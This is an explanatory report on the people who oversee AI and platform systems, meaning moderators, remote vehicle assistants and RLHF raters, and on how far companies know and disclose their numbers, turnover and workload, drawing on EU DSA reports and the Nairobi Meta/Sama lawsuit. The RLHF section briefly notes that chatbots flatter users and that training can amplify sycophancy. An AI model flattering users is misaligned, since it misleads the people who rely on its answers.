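# Do AI developers know the shape of their own human oversight workforce?

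## Who the oversight workers are and what it means to know their numbers

Companies that run AI systems rely on an oversight workforce, the people, employed or contracted, whose judgments check, correct or shape a system's safety-relevant behaviour. Some decide whether a post stays up on a social network. Others advise a driverless car on how to get past a roadblock, or compare two chatbot answers and mark the better one. Many work for a vendor, an outside firm that employs or engages them on the deploying company's behalf, so the deploying company may not know how many of these people it depends on, where they are, or how long they have been in the job.

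### The workers

A content moderator decides whether a post, an account or a chat breaks the law or a platform's rules. The decision directly determines whether a post stays up, and engineers may later use it as a labelled example to train and test automated filters. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) relays a description of moderation as a specialised form of data annotation, done in near real time.

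The mix of people and software is changing fast. Meta (2026) announced in March 2026 that experts would design, train, oversee and evaluate its AI enforcement systems, and that people would keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Language models have since taken over half of all requests for human review at the company, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The remaining moderators presumably spend more time on hard cases and on checking the software's work.

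A remote assistant advises a driverless vehicle without steering it, while a remote driver does steer. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes the two roles by how the person and vehicle interact rather than by the equipment the person uses. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how the robotaxi company's driving software sends an assistant a specific question, then uses or rejects the answer. The software's ability to reject advice is an imperfect safeguard. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

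A preference rater writes, compares or scores model answers that a developer then uses in training. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. Internal documents Cox saw show the contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human-like.

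Ratings of this kind usually reach the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model towards answers that raters prefer. In outline it works like this:

1. Engineers take a model that can already predict text and train it on example answers, so that it follows instructions tolerably well.
2. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because people are inconsistent when they hand out marks, a problem that *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives as the reason for the pairwise format.
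3. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' picks. It assigns each answer a score. In the standard version, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of one point means raters should pick A about 73% of the time.
4. The language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the version it started as.

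In step 4 the reward model stands in for the raters, so no person needs to look at each new answer. The method works this way because human judgment is expensive, but it also means that a habit shared by a few hundred raters can turn up in conversations with hundreds of millions of users. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that RLHF can amplify labellers' biases, along with wordiness and sycophancy. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model; *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names direct preference optimisation as the best known. These methods still learn from people's comparisons, so the raters matter just as much.

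AI labs also have people who read flagged chats, doing a moderator's job on private conversations with a chatbot. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and trained staff then read it in context. They can dismiss the flag or pass the case on for closer investigation, and the company bans users who break its rules badly enough. If a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. The reviewers' decisions mainly affect the user, though the company says it also adjusts its models and detection methods in response to what it observes. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) calls the reviewers "a small team".

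### Five measures

Calling an oversight workforce "small" gives a rough idea of its size, which is only one of five things worth knowing about it. The others are location, training, turnover and workload. Existing guidance tends to cover different things. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for documenting human oversight, has deployers describe their oversight personnel by composition, competencies and responsibility. Its worked example, a hiring system, lists a hiring manager, a technician and compliance officers and explains what each should look out for. That is useful, but a deployer could fill in the whole form without finding out whether these people have time to do the job.

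Even the size of the workforce is ambiguous, because there are three common ways to count staff. Headcount is the number of people employed. Full-time equivalent is the total hours they work in a week divided by the hours in a full-time week. The on-duty count is the number working at a given moment.

The gap between headcount and full-time equivalent can be modest. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) surveyed 19 content moderators in the United States, who reported working 37.7 hours a week on average. With a 40-hour week as the standard, those 19 people come to about 18 full-time equivalents. But the same moderators spent on average only 4.7 hours a day sorting potentially distressing images, so neither count reveals how much of the difficult work the group gets through, or how much of it each person has to absorb. (The sample is tiny and well paid, with more than half earning at least $90,000 a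 year, so it is a poor guide to moderators elsewhere.)

The gap between headcount and the on-duty count is much bigger. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat filled around the clock takes 168 / 40 = 4.2 full-time workers, before allowing for holidays and illness. At that rate, Waymo's approximately 70 assistants on duty at any given time would imply close to 300 full-time workers. A reader who mistook either number for the other would be wrong by a factor of about four.

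Headcounts also become outdated. Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that some moderation teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta disputes that its moderation is dysfunctional and says its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting on violating content. Whether or not Meta is right about quality, a headcount from the start of such a year would badly mislead someone reading it at the end.

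Location affects which laws protect the workers and which languages they are likely to read well. For remote assistants, it also affects how quickly advice arrives. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Training covers what workers learn before they start and how often they refresh it. Companies often say only that reviewers are "trained", which could mean a one-hour video or a six-week course.

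Turnover has a standard formula:

turnover = workers who leave in a year / average headcount

If 120 people leave a team that averages 200 in a year, annual turnover is 60%. Turnover can exceed 100%, meaning the typical post changes hands more than once a year. For raters whom a vendor engages project by project, someone first has to decide when an inactive rater counts as having left. Technology company staff interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) described very high turnover among moderators and a correspondingly large loss of institutional knowledge, but these were impressions, too imprecise to distinguish 60% turnover from 120%.

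The difference matters a good deal. Take a firm with a steady headcount of N that replaces every leaver at once, and suppose each worker is equally likely to leave at any time, at a constant rate r per year. The firm then hires rN people a year. Of the people it hired t years ago, a fraction e^(−rt) are still there. Adding up everyone who joined in the past quarter of a year and is still there, then dividing by N, gives

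share of workers with under three months' tenure = 1 − e^(−0.25r)

At 60% annual turnover, r is 0.6 and the share of beginners is about 14%. At 120%, it is about 26%. So two firms can each report 1,000 moderators when one has about 140 beginners and the other about 260. The gap is larger among experienced staff. About 550 people at the firm with lower turnover have been there more than a year, compared with about 300 at the other.

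If many recruits quit in their first weeks, the firm will have fewer beginners at any one time than the formula predicts for the same turnover, although it will spend more of its effort training people who don't stay. An expanding firm will have more beginners than the formula predicts. Neither difference would show up in the headcount.

Workload needs two more terms. Handling time is the average time a worker spends on one item or request. Utilisation compares the work coming in with the people there to do it:

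utilisation = (items arriving per hour × handling time in hours) / workers on duty

A backlog grows for as long as the ratio stays above 1. For realistic values, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites an earlier finding that platform moderators process 600 to 800 items a day, or roughly 75 to 100 an hour over an eight-hour shift, which is 36 to 48 seconds an item.

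Suppose 9,000 flagged posts arrive every hour and 100 moderators are on duty. At 36 seconds a post, utilisation is 0.9, so the team keeps up and each person has about six minutes an hour to spare. At 48 seconds, utilisation is 1.2, and the queue grows by 1,500 posts an hour, or 12,000 over an eight-hour shift. Reviews could easily slow by that much if the posts get harder or the moderators are less experienced. Second opinions raise utilisation even further. The paper's simulation assumes three independent reviewers for each tweet, which at 36 seconds per reviewer would push utilisation here to 2.7.

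A manager can bring utilisation back under 1 by hiring, or by letting workers make faster, worse decisions. The second option requires no extra spending and doesn't change the headcount, so it helps to look at handling time and error rates together. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in ChatGPT messages. That sounds like utilisation above 1, but confirming it would require arrival and handling figures.

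### Recorded, consolidated, disclosed

Each of the five measures can be visible at three levels. A measure is recorded if the data for it exist somewhere in the supply chain, consolidated if the deploying company holds those data together in a usable form, and disclosed if outsiders can see it.

Suppose a video platform buys moderation from a vendor with 400 staff. The vendor's payroll system records when each person started and left, so a clerk could work out in an afternoon that 300 people left last year, a turnover of 75%. The platform receives a monthly invoice for hours worked and a report on accuracy. The hours always match the contract because the vendor fills every vacancy quickly, so nobody at the platform has seen the turnover figure or had any particular reason to ask for it. The turnover is recorded but not consolidated. If the platform obtained the dates, combined them with those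 from its other vendors and did not share the result, the figure would be consolidated but not disclosed.

Arrangements like this exist at AI labs. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that several data work platforms "are responsible for engaging and managing data workers" on its projects. Those platforms must hold some records of whom they engage, but the statement doesn't show whether Anthropic has ever put the records together. Distance inside a company can also limit what employees know about the workers. The people interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* described moderators' daily experience as inaccessible to other employees.

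Outsiders often find it hard to tell which level a figure has reached. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's safety chief could not say how many of the company's remote assistants worked overseas. "I just don't have that number," he said, as The Blaze reported. In a written answer to Senator Edward J. Markey that same month, Waymo said that half of them did. The company may have had the number all along without its witness knowing it, or someone may have had to compile it. In the same inquiry, all seven companies that Markey's office approached refused to say how often assistants step in to help the cars. It is hard to believe that Waymo, at least, doesn't know this, because a company that can state the median delay on its connections can almost certainly count the requests that pass over them. That count is the arrival rate in the utilisation formula, so without it nobody outside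 the company can work out whether 70 assistants are enough.

When companies disclose only part of their staffing data, outsiders have to estimate the rest. To estimate how many moderators at Twitter/X dealt with hate speech, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* had to multiply staff counts from an October 2023 filing by a 31% share of decisions from a 2024 report, and assume that the share had stayed the same. The assumption is reasonable enough, but the company could presumably have supplied the real figure.

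The distinction matters most when choosing a remedy. If a company has a figure and withholds it, the remedy is a duty to disclose it, perhaps confidentially to a regulator if the figure is commercially sensitive. That duty would achieve little against the imaginary video platform, which could truthfully reply that it does not know its worker turnover, or could make up a plausible estimate. The platform needs a contract clause that obliges the vendor to hand over start and leaving dates, with an agreed definition of a leaver. If nobody in the chain records the data, someone has to start recording it first. A disclosure rule that covers only the figures a company already holds could make matters worse, since the easiest way to comply would be never to ask the vendor.

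## What social media platforms report about moderators when the law requires it

The European Union already requires disclosure about one kind of oversight worker, the content moderator. Its Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on how online services deal with illegal content and enforce their own rules, makes the largest platforms publish moderator staffing figures twice a year. The platforms don't have to calculate moderator turnover to comply.

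The duty comes from Article 42(2) of the Act, which covers very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Point (a) requires each platform to publish the human resources it dedicates to moderating its service in the EU, broken down by official language. Point (b) adds the moderators' qualifications and language skills, and the training and support they receive. Point (c) covers the accuracy of automated moderation in each language. Most smaller platforms, and very large search engines, must report on their moderation decisions and how they train and assist their moderators, but don't have to publish the moderators' numbers, qualifications or language skills.

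At first, platforms chose their own format for these reports. X's first report, in November 2023, gave a total of 2,294 moderators and listed one who spoke Dutch. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced these formats with a common template. Platforms began collecting data for it on 1 July 2025 and published the first reports that used it, covering the second half of that year, in early 2026.

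### The staffing table, field by field

The template's staffing table counts moderators by type and language. Every row names the service, the reporting period and the quantity being reported, then gives a number, with space for a comment. Platforms have to fill in three quantities:

- internal moderators, whom the provider employs directly;
- external moderators, who work for a company outside the provider's corporate group;
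- moderators of either kind with "sufficient linguistic expertise", first as a total and then for each of the EU's 24 official languages.

The first two definitions don't cover everyone. For example, an Irish subsidiary might run a platform in Europe while a sister company in the United States employs some of its moderators. Under a literal reading, those moderators are neither internal, because the provider doesn't employ them directly, nor external, because their employer belongs to the same group. A freelancer with no employer also fits neither definition. Platforms presumably report such people in some row, but two platforms could easily choose different rows.

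Platforms report moderator totals in full-time equivalents. For languages, the Commission sets the threshold at B2, the fourth of six levels on the standard European scale, and applies it only to understanding. Someone at B2 can follow a news article comfortably but may not be able to tell a threat from a joke between teenagers.

Platforms count each moderator once in the total and once in every language the moderator knows well enough. Ten people who all read German, French and English would appear as 10 in the total and 10 in each of the three language rows. The language rows can add up to far more than the workforce, and readers can't use them to calculate how many people spend their day on German posts.

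A second template collects free text, up to 5,000 characters per field. Four of its fields cover moderators' qualifications, their training, their support, and how the platform counted its staff. The table below compares both templates against the five measures.

| Measure | Required as a number | Required as free text | Not required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Internal, external and total moderators; moderators by language | Counting method | Number on duty at a given moment |
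| Location | Nothing | Nothing | Country or site of work |
| Training | Nothing | Type, frequency and content | Length |
| Turnover | Nothing | Nothing | Leavers, joiners, time in the job |
| Workload | Nothing per worker | Nothing | Handling time, items per worker |

So size is the only measure that platforms must report as a number. Readers can't reliably infer moderators' locations from their languages, because a Portuguese speaker could be working in Lisbon, São Paulo or Manila.

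The training field in the Commission's template is weaker than it looks because the Commission doesn't ask how long the training lasts. X's *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September 2024, which predates the template, also omits the length of training, though it describes the training in detail. Moderators attend classroom sessions and then do supervised work on live cases, with same-day coaching after each mistake. Those returning from long leave take refresher courses.

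The template also requires platforms to report the median time they take to act on a user's notice and the number of moderation measures they took without automation. Both figures are incomplete measures of workload. The median time includes hours spent waiting in a queue, so it isn't handling time. A reader could easily confuse the two in X's 2024 report, which uses the label "median handle time" for figures between 5.7 and 46.8 hours on government removal orders, although 46.8 hours is far too long for a moderator to spend reading a post. The count of measures leaves out everything a moderator examined and decided to leave up.

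TikTok's figures suggest how much that omits. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) relays that the company removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them by automated systems with no human review. Divided among TikTok's 3,738 moderators over some 130 working days, the remaining 6.1 million or so come to 13 removals per person per day. Moderators elsewhere have processed 600 to 800 items a day, so removals are probably a small fraction of what TikTok's moderators look at, and their actual workload can't be worked out from these figures.

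### What the counts show

Most of the moderator totals have fallen. X's fell from 2,294 in November 2023 to 1,275 in its 2024 report, and Social Media Today reports 1,059 for the second half of 2025. TikTok's fell 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, although the 2026 figure is 64 higher than the previous half-year's.

Meta reported about 7,700 EU moderators in the first harmonised round and about 5,900 in the second, according to Social Media Today. The drop fits the company's stated plans. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta would soon cut back its use of vendors. Readers can use the separate rows for internal and external moderators to check whether the cuts fell on vendors' staff, as Meta said they would, or on its own employees as well.

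Comparing two successive totals can also show the minimum number of departures. If Meta counted the same way both times, the equivalent of at least 1,800 full-time moderators left or moved to other work between the two reports, about 26% of the average for the period. The true figure is higher if Meta hired any moderators in that time. The method gives no minimum for TikTok, whose total rose by 64, because that could mean that nobody left and 64 people joined, or that 1,000 left and 1,064 joined.

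X's 2024 report allows a better estimate, because X included something the later template doesn't require, a count of moderators by years in their current role. It listed 422 people with less than a year and 47 with seven years or more. (The rows add up to 1,329, which is 54 more than the total of 1,275 that X gives on the same page. X doesn't explain the difference.)

X's total fell by 1,019 between November 2023 and the 2024 report, roughly a year later. The average of the two totals is about 1,785, so turnover was at least 57%. If all 422 people who were new to their role were also new to the company, another 422 must have left, and turnover was 81%. Anyone who joined and quit between the two reports would push it higher. These estimates include layoffs and assume that X counted the same way each time.

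The formula for a steady workforce would have badly underestimated turnover at X, because X was shrinking. It replaced only some of the moderators who left, so it had fewer beginners than a steady company with the same turnover. With about a third of moderators in their first year, the formula gives annual turnover of around 40%. If the reports had a column for the number of leavers, turnover would not have to be inferred.

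### Whether the numbers can be compared

The Commission introduced the template largely so that outsiders could compare platforms. In *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), it gave the example of comparing how many moderation decisions each platform makes on scams or the protection of minors, which is easier than comparing platforms' staff.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, audited the first harmonised reports from eight large platforms and found problems in the reporting of all eight, including several in the staffing tables. TikTok entered country codes in place of language codes for seven of the 24 languages, such as "ie" instead of "ga" for Irish. The auditors could work out what TikTok meant, but YouTube's entries were more troublesome. YouTube left out the total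 for its language table and listed 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without saying what they do. They might judge images or read posts through machine translation, which are very different kinds of oversight.

X listed slightly more moderators proficient in English than moderators in total. Trujillo and colleagues treat this as an error, and it may well be one, but X may also have counted the two figures in different units. The Commission's instructions specify full-time equivalents for the total but don't clearly say whether the language rows should count full-time equivalents or people. If full time is 40 hours a week, a platform with 1,100 moderators who all speak English and work 38 hours on average could enter 1,100 in the English row and 1,045 as its total, and believe it had followed the instructions.

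Meta and X also differ on who counts as an English-speaking moderator. Meta put all its moderators in the English row, although only 4% of them work exclusively in English. The row is accurate, but it doesn't show how many people review English posts. X's 2024 report counted only the 1,117 people whose primary language was English. It left English out of its list of secondary languages, so it didn't count the English of the other 158 moderators.

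The Commission requires a separate report for each service, but Facebook and Instagram share their moderators, so a reader who added the two services' staff numbers together would count the same people twice.

The biggest distortion comes from geography. Article 42(2) concerns moderation of the service offered in the EU, but moderators often handle posts from all over the world. X wrote in 2024 that its 1,275 people worked on reports globally, not only on EU matters. Some of Meta's Spanish and Portuguese speakers work on content from outside the EU. Social Media Today nonetheless describes X's fall from 2,294 to 1,059 people as a fall in EU staffing.

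X had about 65 million monthly users in the EU in the second half of 2025. If its 1,059 moderators worked only for them, each would cover about 61,000 users. X has also claimed 500 to 600 million monthly users worldwide, and if the same moderators serve all of them, each covers roughly half a million. TikTok had about 49,000 EU users per moderator in the same period. The staffing table doesn't show whether X's moderators serve only EU users, so TikTok could be slightly better staffed than X or ten times better staffed.

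X also says its moderators provide 24-hour coverage. Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes 4.2 full-time workers, so X's 1,059 full-time equivalents would keep about 250 people on duty at a time. Coverage is thinner for rare languages. If a platform has one full-time Bulgarian speaker, a threat posted in Bulgarian on a Friday night may have to wait until Monday for someone who can read it.

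Platforms publish up to two months after a reporting period ends, and the template has no field for the date of a staff count. Any cuts Meta made in autumn 2026 need not appear until the end of February 2027. Platforms can also revise published reports. Snap, for example, replaced Snapchat's first harmonised report after five weeks with the *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026). Corrections are welcome if the old version stays available, as Snap's did. Even the crude turnover estimates above depend on old reports. The regulation requires platforms to keep reports public for at least five years, but the European Commission notes in its index that not all services keep their earlier ones online.

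Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check every file before publication. That would catch a wrong language code or an English row larger than the total, but not a well-formatted number that means something different at each company. To fix that, the Commission would also have to tighten its definitions. It would help a lot to clarify whether language rows count people or full-time equivalents, and what share of moderators' time goes to EU content.

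### Moderators and the volume of posts

A count of moderators by language means little unless we also know how much people post in that language. Tonneau and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*. They took moderator counts from six companies' EU reports between summer 2023 and autumn 2024 and averaged them over the period. If a platform listed no moderators for an official EU language, they counted it as zero.

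Tonneau and colleagues then estimated the volume of content in each language, using 375 million tweets for X and a random sample of about 26,000 videos for YouTube. They identified the language of each item with software and corrected the software's estimates against labels from native speakers. They divided the number of moderators by the volume of content to get a staffing rate for each language, which they expressed relative to English.

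YouTube, Meta and TikTok had at least one moderator for nearly every official EU language, but X, LinkedIn and Snapchat had large gaps. The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* relays that 16 million X users in the EU (14%) had no moderator for their national language. Neither did 8 million LinkedIn users and 7 million Snapchat users.

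The primary and secondary languages that X lists for its moderators in its 2024 report cover only 12 of the EU's 24 official languages. Czech, Danish, Finnish, Hungarian, Romanian and Swedish are among the 12 missing, as is Dutch, for which X had reported one speaker in 2023.

X's moderators were spread very unevenly across the languages that had any. English had about 27 moderators for every million daily posts. Portuguese had 9% of the English staffing level relative to the volume of posts, and Spanish and Arabic had 7% each, which implies roughly two moderators per million daily posts in Spanish. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian, although it had 78 times as many posts. On YouTube, Portuguese, Spanish and Arabic averaged 55% of the English level, while most other European languages had higher levels than English.

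(One detail in The Media Leader's account doesn't add up. It describes Bulgarian as better staffed than English on X, with one moderator for about 92,000 posts a day. That is 11 per million, well below 27, so at least one of these figures must be off. The much larger gap for Spanish doesn't depend on it.)

The 16 million figure counts users by their country's official language, but people often post in another language. In the countries concerned, the languages that X did not cover made up 31% of tweets on average. A Danish user who posts in English, for example, does have moderators who can read those posts. A language missing from a report might also have a moderator whom the platform didn't list, though a platform legally required to list its moderators has little reason to leave any out.

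According to The Media Leader, Tonneau and colleagues caution that even English, with 27 moderators per million posts, may have too few. The number of posts also doesn't show how many are harmful. X's allocation would be about right if Spanish posts broke the rules a tenth as often as English ones, but that seems very unlikely. A gap this wide is hard to explain unless X put its moderators where English speakers were.

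YouTube's lower rates for Spanish and Portuguese are less certain, because much of the content in those languages comes from Latin America. If a platform reports only the moderators who work on EU content while researchers count videos from the whole world, those languages will look understaffed even when they aren't. This is much less of a problem for X, which read the law loosely and reported its global headcount.

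The harmonised template makes the study harder to repeat because it has rows only for the official languages of the EU. It leaves out Arabic, as well as Turkish, Russian and Ukrainian, which millions of people in the EU speak. Platforms may add further breakdowns, but one with few Arabic moderators would have little incentive to report the number. Tonneau and colleagues want platforms to publish the volume of content in each language, the prevalence of harmful content and the capacity of their moderators. These figures would give outsiders much of what they need to calculate utilisation, which they currently can't do.

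### Asking the company directly

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can instead send a company a legal notice with specific questions, which the company must answer. In 2023 it asked X about its handling of online hate and requested staff numbers from just before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and from the end of May 2023, after the job cuts.

The regulator published the answers in January 2024. X's trust and safety staff had fallen by 30% worldwide. The number of trust and safety engineers had fallen by 80%, and the number of moderators on X's own payroll by 52%. The number of contracted moderators, who made up most of the moderation workforce, had fallen by only about 12%.

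The EU's staffing table could not have shown these cuts. It has no row for engineers, so a company could dismiss everyone who maintains its abuse filters and still report the same number of moderators. The EU's routine figures for X also start in 2023, after the cuts, whereas eSafety could choose dates before and after the event it wanted to examine. X's answers show that it could assemble figures for both its employees and its contractors on two specific dates, though it had not published them before a regulator asked.

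A notice captures only two moments, whereas the EU reports continue over time and would reveal a slow decline that nobody had thought to ask about. A notice also depends on the company's willingness to answer. An earlier eSafety notice to X, about child sexual exploitation, asked how many safety staff remained after the cuts, among other questions. X left some parts blank and answered others incompletely, and in October 2023 the regulator fined it 610,500 Australian dollars.

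## Outsourced moderation and what the client company can see

X could tell eSafety how much its contracted workforce had shrunk because a client has to know roughly how many people it is paying for. Clients can often see much more than headcount. In a Kenyan lawsuit over the dismissal of Facebook moderators, both sides gave sworn statements about what Meta's software recorded and what stayed with the vendor. These statements have not been tested at trial, but they are far more detailed than any transparency report.

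### Meta's vendors in Nairobi

Sama, an outsourcing company headquartered in San Francisco, began moderating for Facebook in Nairobi in March 2019. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reported that Sama provided most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. In January 2023 Sama announced it was leaving the moderation business, which meant about 260 moderators would lose their jobs. Meta had already found a new vendor, Majorel.

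The moderators sued all three companies, arguing that the redundancies were retaliation for an earlier lawsuit by a former colleague, Daniel Motaung. Sama replied that it wanted to concentrate on its other business, labelling data for AI systems. *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (Kenya Law, 2023), the ruling on the moderators' request for interim orders, summarises both sides' statements.

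According to Sama, Meta hired Sama's parent company, which subcontracted the work to the Kenyan subsidiary. News of a moderator's resignation in Nairobi would have had to pass through both companies to reach Meta, which had a contract only with the parent.

### What Meta's software recorded

The moderators worked in a Meta system called SRT. By their account, it operated like this:

1. SRT sent the moderator a ticket, which is a post to review, and Meta's rules determined what could stay up.
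2. The moderator made a decision. SRT kept a record of how long each person took on average and how accurate their decisions were, and Meta set targets for both.
3. SRT also tracked working time, including how long people spent in the bathroom.
4. Sama's managers copied the results onto payslips, and Meta sent money that included any performance bonuses.

Sama agreed that the moderators used SRT, but said that its own managers, not Meta's, tracked their work. Both accounts could be true, because a Sama team leader may have been the only person who looked at a moderator's numbers each morning, even though Meta's system stored them. If SRT worked as the moderators described, Meta had data on the handling time and accuracy of the whole Nairobi team in one place, whether or not anyone at Meta used it.

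Sama managed its staff and their personnel records through separate software. It also arranged their counselling and medical insurance and handled their work permits. The table shows who held what, according to the statements in the case.

| Information | Meta | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and handling time | Targets and results in SRT | Results copied from SRT |
| Number of moderators | Set by Meta, according to one moderator | Recruitment and contracts |
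| Training | Materials, according to one moderator | Delivery of the course |
| Resignations and dismissals | No sign of individual records | Personnel files |
| Illness and counselling | No sign of individual records | Counselling schedule, insurance, requests for different shifts |

Meta knew about the largest departure. Sama said it moved the moderators' last day from the end of February to the end of March 2023 because Meta wanted more time to get the new vendor ready. The statements don't show whether Meta also knew how many people resigned in an ordinary month.

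Even if Meta had asked Sama for its turnover, the answer could have been misleading. Sama had a separate contract with Meta for data annotation, and a moderator who transferred to that work would have stopped moderating Facebook posts without counting in Sama's company-wide turnover. Turnover can also overstate the loss. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) found that four vendors (Teleperformance, Majorel, Sama and Concentrix) dominated moderation in the languages studied. Someone who quits one of these firms to moderate Facebook at another adds to the first firm's turnover, but Meta keeps their experience. A client therefore needs to know how many people left its own project, and ideally where they went.

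### Training and daily workload

One group of moderators described three weeks of training on Facebook's rules, with tests in the fourth week and live work about a week after that. Another moderator said her training took a month. The moderators called the training rushed and said they weren't allowed to take notes. Sama answered that nobody had complained about this at the time. A figure of three or four weeks is more specific than the EU's transparency template requires. Meta could see what its materials covered, but Sama was present at the training and would have known how many hours each recruit attended.

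The two sides disagreed more sharply about workload. One moderator said she had to process 500 to 1,000 items a day, averaging no more than 60 seconds each. Sama called this impossible, since 1,000 items at 60 seconds each would take more than 16 hours.

Sama's arithmetic is right, but it treats a maximum as the average. An eight-hour shift, minus the hour and a half of breaks that Sama said it allowed, leaves 6.5 hours. A moderator would then need to average 47 seconds an item to review 500 items, or 23 seconds to review 1,000. The 47-second average is comfortably within the limit. Averaging 23 seconds would be very hard with videos, because moderators were told to watch the first and last 15 seconds of each one, but it might be manageable with a queue of short comments. So 500 items is believable for a normal day and 1,000 for an unusual one.

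Sama also denied that anyone was disciplined for being slow, while the moderators said speed affected their pay. Both claims could again be true if slow workers kept their jobs but lost their bonuses. If SRT logged every ticket, Meta could settle the question of volume by publishing the daily average.

Older global figures suggest a much lighter load. Paul Barrett's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a 2020 report for New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, described about 15,000 people reviewing about three million Facebook items a day. That is 200 items each, or 280 if everyone works five days a week. But the 15,000 presumably included trainees, people on leave and specialists with slow, difficult cases, so this company-wide average is a poor guide to the workload at any one site and doesn't refute the Nairobi account.

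More recent research mostly describes moderators' working conditions without measuring them. Elswah and colleagues interviewed moderators and others for studies of Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, and concluded that moderators for languages other than English were often overworked and underpaid, with few breaks. They also surveyed 562 social media users, but that survey did not measure moderators' workload or training.

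They found that vendors often assign moderators posts from across a whole region, including posts in dialects the moderators don't speak well, which leads to mistakes that a client could easily miss. If the person checking a Moroccan post for accuracy comes from the same country as the moderator and has the same trouble with the dialect, the mistake may enter Meta's records as a correct decision.

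### Turnover

No reliable figure exists for annual turnover among Meta's outsourced moderators or outsourced moderators in general. The estimates of 57% to 81% for X come from a single company that was making large cuts.

Even an annual turnover rate for each vendor would miss the effect of changing vendors. Suppose a client has 260 moderators at one vendor, with turnover of 60% a year. In a steady state, about 36 of them would have less than three months' experience. If the client switches to a vendor that hires 260 different people, all of the moderators are beginners. Each vendor can truthfully report an ordinary resignation rate, and the client's invoices may show 260 people throughout.

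Something like this was under way in Nairobi, where Majorel had recruited and begun training a new workforce. Sama's moderators alleged that Majorel was rejecting them because they had worked for Sama. Majorel denied discriminating against them and said it was entitled to choose its own staff. The court's interim orders then barred Meta from giving Majorel the work. By Majorel's account, it had to make more than 200 people redundant in December 2023, so many of the replacements lost their jobs too.

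### Illness and sick leave

Much about moderators' health can stay hidden from the client company. Sama said that its moderators saw a counsellor every two weeks and could ask for extra sessions. The moderators replied that the counsellors weren't qualified to treat trauma. Sama's lawyer later pointed out that at the interim stage the moderators had produced only one medical report, a diagnosis of insomnia. In December 2024, the Guardian reported that a Nairobi psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the people suing.

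That figure can't be turned into a rate for all moderators, because people who sue over psychological harm are more likely to have suffered it. The diagnoses emerged from a lawsuit, years after most of the work, and an accuracy score in SRT would not have revealed them.

A vendor could produce a sickness rate far more quickly. In October 2023 the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia reported that about a fifth of the staff at a Barcelona site, which the Canadian company Telus ran for Meta, were on sick leave for psychological reasons. If 20% of a site's staff are absent, a headcount of 2,000 represents 1,600 people available to work. A client that pays for hours worked would see the 1,600 on its invoices without necessarily learning why the other 400 were missing. (Meta ended the Barcelona contract in 2025, and Telus cut about 2,000 jobs.)

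There is a good reason for Meta not to see individual medical records, since a moderator may not want a client to know about their depression. This concern doesn't apply to a site-wide total, which Telus could have reported every month.

Outsiders may not even know that a site exists. *Wellbeing in Crisis*, a student policy report by Heyworth, names Accra in Ghana alongside Nairobi as a key location for Meta's outsourced moderation. The public learned about conditions in Accra largely from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. In April 2025 it described about 150 moderators working there for Majorel, by then part of Teleperformance, and reported suicide attempts among them. On its website, Meta had mentioned only "over 20 sites" worldwide, with more than 15,000 reviewers at its partner companies. Meta evidently had a list of its sites but did not disclose it.

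### Whether Meta was the employer

In June 2023 Justice Ongaya, the judge at the interim hearing, found that Meta was the moderators' principal employer and that Sama was "merely the agent, foreman, manager or factor". He based this on Meta's control of the work. Meta owned the work, supplied the digital workspace, set the rules, supervised performance through software, and used the results to calculate pay. Sama recruited and trained the moderators and provided their office space.

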